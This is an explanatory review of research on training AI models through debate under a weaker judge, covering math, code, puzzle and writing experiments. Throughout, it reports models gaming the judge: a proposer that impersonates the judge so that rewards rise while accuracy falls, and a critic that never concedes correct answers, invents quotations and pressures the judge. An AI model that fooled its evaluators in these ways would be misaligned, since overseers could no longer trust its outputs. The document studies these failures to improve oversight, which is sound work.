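The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues removed the second answer. A model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class acted as the proposer, which wrote a solution to a competition-style math problem, and as the critic, which argued against that solution. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the proposer's final answer was correct. The judge received no training. It could solve about 67% of the test problems itself, slightly more than the proposer could at first, but the proposer soon overtook it.

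The judge gave eight verdicts on each exchange. If six favored the proposer, the proposer earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. To train both roles, the program chose one turn at random, generated several versions of it, and reinforced the ones that earned higher rewards. The speakers could reason privately before writing, and the judge saw only what they wrote.

For comparison, the experimenters trained the same model on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and on an exact answer key.

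| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while rewards kept rising |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy leveled off |

The estimate that the critic recovered 45% of the gap is rough, partly because the ceiling comes from a single training run. If the true ceiling were 75.9%, the bottom of its 95% interval, the critic would have recovered 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but note that this figure is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

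They consider the stability more important than the two extra points, and that seems right. A developer needs an answer key to see the peak and stop training there. Without one, the developer may well end up with the model from later in training.

The critic's main effect was to keep the judge's verdicts informative. Without a critic, the proposer learned to impersonate the judge, and the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as it increasingly copied the proposer's steps. With a critic, the judge kept working through the solution. Different training settings could explain some of this stability, because the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions.

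A second test is less open to that objection because it compares two kinds of debate. The experimenters weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts were most reliable when the proposer could reply to the critic, less reliable with a critic alone, and least reliable with no critic. When the proposer could reply, training with the weakened judge produced a proposer nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and a critic alone. Adding the reply did not help the normal judge.

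Training also largely overrode instructions to mislead. When the experimenters told the proposer to give wrong answers, it did so at first, once writing, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". It later ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as it did without it. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is a mild test, because an instruction is probably easier to train away than a goal the model has learned.

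### Why the critic needed a word limit

The critic speaks after reading the solution, so it can tailor its attack. The judge also favored longer responses. Without a length limit, the critic won almost every exchange by writing more, and Kenton and colleagues report in a blog post that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. A likely reason is that a proposer that always loses gets a reward of about zero for right and wrong solutions alike, so training doesn't favor the right ones. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented the collapse, with similar results.

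The critic still didn't become honest. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early on it often did. But it earned points only when the judge ruled against the proposer, and by the end of training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, whichever instructions it had. It learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped, which was useful, and to quibble about the wording of the problem, which seldom won a majority of the judge's eight votes. With the weakened judge, it also invented quotations.

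Kenton and colleagues can tolerate some of this because they plan to keep only the proposer's first response and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the ideal critic to a defense attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They are less happy with how their critic behaved. For example, it demanded a verdict in capital letters.

In a separate test, the experimenters trained only the critic, using the answer key. It learned fairly well when its only task was to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. A critic that can identify a wrong answer may therefore still be unable to show a weaker judge why it is wrong.

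### When the verdicts get worse but the answers get better

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of a similar experiment that Wells and colleagues ran at about the same time. Wells and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model on problems from MATH, also with a weaker judge. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The model could already solve most of these problems, which Kenton and colleagues think is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. That limit may also have made real flaws harder for the critic to find.

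A proposer can improve even while the critic is fooling the judge. The table shows how, using two invented judges and a proposer whose solutions are right 80% of the time.

| Judge | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 90% | 78% |
| Harsh, under the critic's influence | 30% | 10% | 42% |

The harsh judge gives the more useful training signal, even though it is wrong more often than a coin flip. It rewards a right solution three times as much as a wrong one, while the lenient judge rewards a right solution only about 6% more. This difference matters because training usually compares several attempts at the same problem.

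A badly placed threshold does less damage in training than in checking a single answer, because it affects every attempt. In this respect, training is more like choosing between answers. Debate training therefore looks more promising for open-ended work than you would expect from the judge's accuracy. But if every attempt at a problem is wrong, training will reinforce the most convincing wrong answer.

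This advantage has limits. Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions at once and rewarding the one it preferred, without a critic. They hoped that seeing a correct solution would make a wrong one less convincing, but the model learned to fool the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. The judge preferred some solutions for reasons other than correctness, and the model learned those preferences more efficiently from direct comparisons. The test was preliminary, but it suggests that a format that makes judging easier may not make training safer.

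Splitting the solution into short numbered steps didn't work either. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster, possibly because the model spent effort on the format instead of the math.

### Selecting the best of many attempts

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested a cheaper substitute for training. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That is more than 50,000 pieces of writing per problem, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model then estimated the chance that the proposer was right.

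Instead of changing the model, the researchers changed which of its attempts counted. Under best-of-ten selection, the proposer draws ten of its 50 solutions at random, with replacement, and keeps the one the judge rates highest. If *r* is a solution's rank, with 50 for the best, the chance of keeping it is

(*r*/50)¹⁰ − ((*r* − 1)/50)¹⁰

The judge's favorite solution is therefore kept 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a random pick, and one of its top five is kept 65% of the time. The critic can likewise keep the critique that hurts the solution most. Because the researchers could adjust each speaker separately, they could see which one's improvement mattered.

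The experiment used 28 problems from three sources: LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (the original version of the grid puzzles), and miniF2F (math statements to prove in the proof-checking language Lean). With no critic, selecting solutions by the judge's rating raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles but lowered it on the programming problems, so the proposer was winning more often with worse programs.

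Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate. Also selecting the critic's best attacks made almost no further difference. A rebuttal from the proposer helped on programs and puzzles but hurt on Lean proofs, where the proposer won more often but was right less often. Debate also worked better than letting the proposer think for longer on programs and puzzles, but worse on Lean proofs.

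The result for critics seems to conflict with the Gemini experiment, in which Kenton and colleagues found that frozen critics did no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic had to train alongside the proposer. But selection is a much weaker pressure than training. Unlike a proposer that picks among 50 existing solutions, one in training can discover a trick that works on every problem, and may then learn to get past a critic that never changes. Arcadia Alignment similarly suggests that a stronger critic may become useful only once the proposer has learned to beat an ordinary one, but it calls its evidence inconclusive because selecting the strongest critiques from a small pool makes the estimates noisy.

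The researchers also weakened the critics by turning off Sonnet's private reasoning to save money. As a result, a critic often announced several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust the critic.

### Training without an answer key

These experiments all removed the answer options but kept tasks with an exact answer. Only the runs that set the ceiling used the answer key to reward the Gemini proposer. A developer could therefore use the other runs' training method on essays, but without an answer key it would be hard to tell whether the training had worked.

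Without an answer key, debate could easily have looked like the worse method to Kenton and colleagues, because the judge's ratings rose steadily without a critic and rose less with one.

This makes results on open-ended writing hard to interpret. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on creative writing and research reports. A writer model produces a draft, the critic suggests changes, and the writer revises. Another model then scores the critic from 1 to 10 based on whether it found a real weakness, whether the writer followed the advice, and whether the weak part improved. The critic trains on these scores, the writer trains to prefer its successful revisions to its drafts, and the cycle repeats.

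A trained critic with 8 billion parameters produced better results than an untrained one with 120 billion. Training the critic and the writer together raised the writer's score on WritingBench, a collection of writing tasks, from 72.3 to 76.7. So a critic can be trained without answer options or an answer key. But this critic is a helpful editor with no incentive to attack sound work. Models also awarded all the scores, so the gain could reflect better writing, writing that suits AI judges, or both.

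Kim and colleagues also found that a model judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but these critiques did little on average to improve the writer's revisions. This suggests that experimenters can't test a critic for open-ended work just by asking whether its critiques look good.

Helping a judge spot mistakes may also require a different critic than helping a model write. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) compared six sets of instructions for critics in data cleaning. The critic that acted as a collaborator improved error detection the most, by 27 points, but was among the worst when the task was to generate an answer. On generation tasks, critics were more likely to make a good answer bad than to fix a bad one.

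Some researchers have used debate to assess open-ended work without training the speakers. *MADRAG* (2026) describes a way to grade essays one trait at a time, in which an advocate points out an essay's strengths and a skeptic points out its weaknesses. The skeptic is not allowed to mention anything good. This restores fixed sides without a second essay, but it also means the skeptic must argue against even an excellent essay. The judge gets an example essay for every possible score to help weigh the two cases. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) found that debate was little or no better than a lone judge at checking AI safety research for sabotage.

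Kenton and colleagues suggest using a stronger judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for ground truth when models are trained on tasks with no answer key. This would expose tricks that fool only the weaker judge used in training, but it would miss tricks that fool both, and AI judges often make the same mistakes.

### The arguments about whether the gains will carry over

The table sets out the main arguments and what each predicts for a proposer and critic trained on essays or plans.

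| Argument | Who makes it | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A critic can expose flaws and cheap tricks without any answer options | Kenton and colleagues | Debate keeps training honest on open-ended work too |
| The speakers' advantage came from a text that the judge couldn't see | Arnesen and colleagues, as a caution about their own result | Debate helps less when the speakers are better at reasoning but have no extra information |
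| With no definite right answer, a judge has trouble telling sound criticism from persuasive criticism | Kenton and colleagues, as a caution about theirs | The critic wins by rhetoric, and training rewards writing that survives rhetoric |
| A long argument can hide a flaw that nobody can locate | Barnes and Christiano | Gains on short problems disappear on long ones |

The Gemini experiment is good evidence against the strongest version of the argument about hidden texts. Debate still affected how well training went, even though the judge could read everything the proposer and critic could, apart from their private reasoning. This effect is separate from the large gains in judge accuracy on QuALITY, which depended on quotations from a hidden story and on hearing a case for each of two answers. A proposer and a critic arguing about one plan have neither, so a ten-point gain on QuALITY does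 not predict how much a critic will help with the plan.

The best reason to expect some transfer is that the tricks weren't specific to math. Impersonating the judge and writing in an authoritative tone would work just as well in an essay. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their problems, the ability to please the judge carried over to new problems more readily than the ability to solve them. If the tricks are this general, a critic's habit of pointing them out may also transfer.

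Open-ended work could even be easier to critique in one way. The judge in the math experiment had to judge the final answer alone. A faulty step didn't prove that answer wrong, so the judge might still have had to solve the problem. In a proof or a plan, a faulty step may be enough to justify rejection.

On the other hand, the critic's quibbles usually failed in math because the judge could see that they didn't affect the answer. If the critic of the clinic's plan objects that staff may be tired by Sunday evening, the judge has no calculation to show whether this matters, and a proposer in training might learn to fill its plans with reassurances about rest breaks while the copying speed stays wrong. Arcadia Alignment worries that models will become more convincing faster than they become more accurate in this way. It started with checkable tasks because it reasoned that if debate training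 fails there, it will almost certainly fail on fuzzier ones. Success on checkable tasks is much weaker evidence that debate training will work on fuzzier ones.

The results so far are at most weak evidence against the argument about hidden flaws. Competition problems have fairly short solutions, and Geoffrey Irving has said that oversight experiments since the original work on the problem have been too underpowered to detect it. He hopes for more trials with people and for datasets designed to look for arguments with hidden flaws.

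A direct test would have experts grade work from the end of training without knowing which method produced it. Suppose one run used a critic and another didn't, and two experts each spent half an hour on every plan, with 100 plans from each run. The grading would take 200 hours, less than the experts on Hard2Verify spent. If about three-quarters of the plans were sound, the test could reliably detect a difference of about 20 percentage points, enough to reveal a severe drop in quality. Detecting a two-point gain like the one Kenton and colleagues measured would require several thousand plans from each run.
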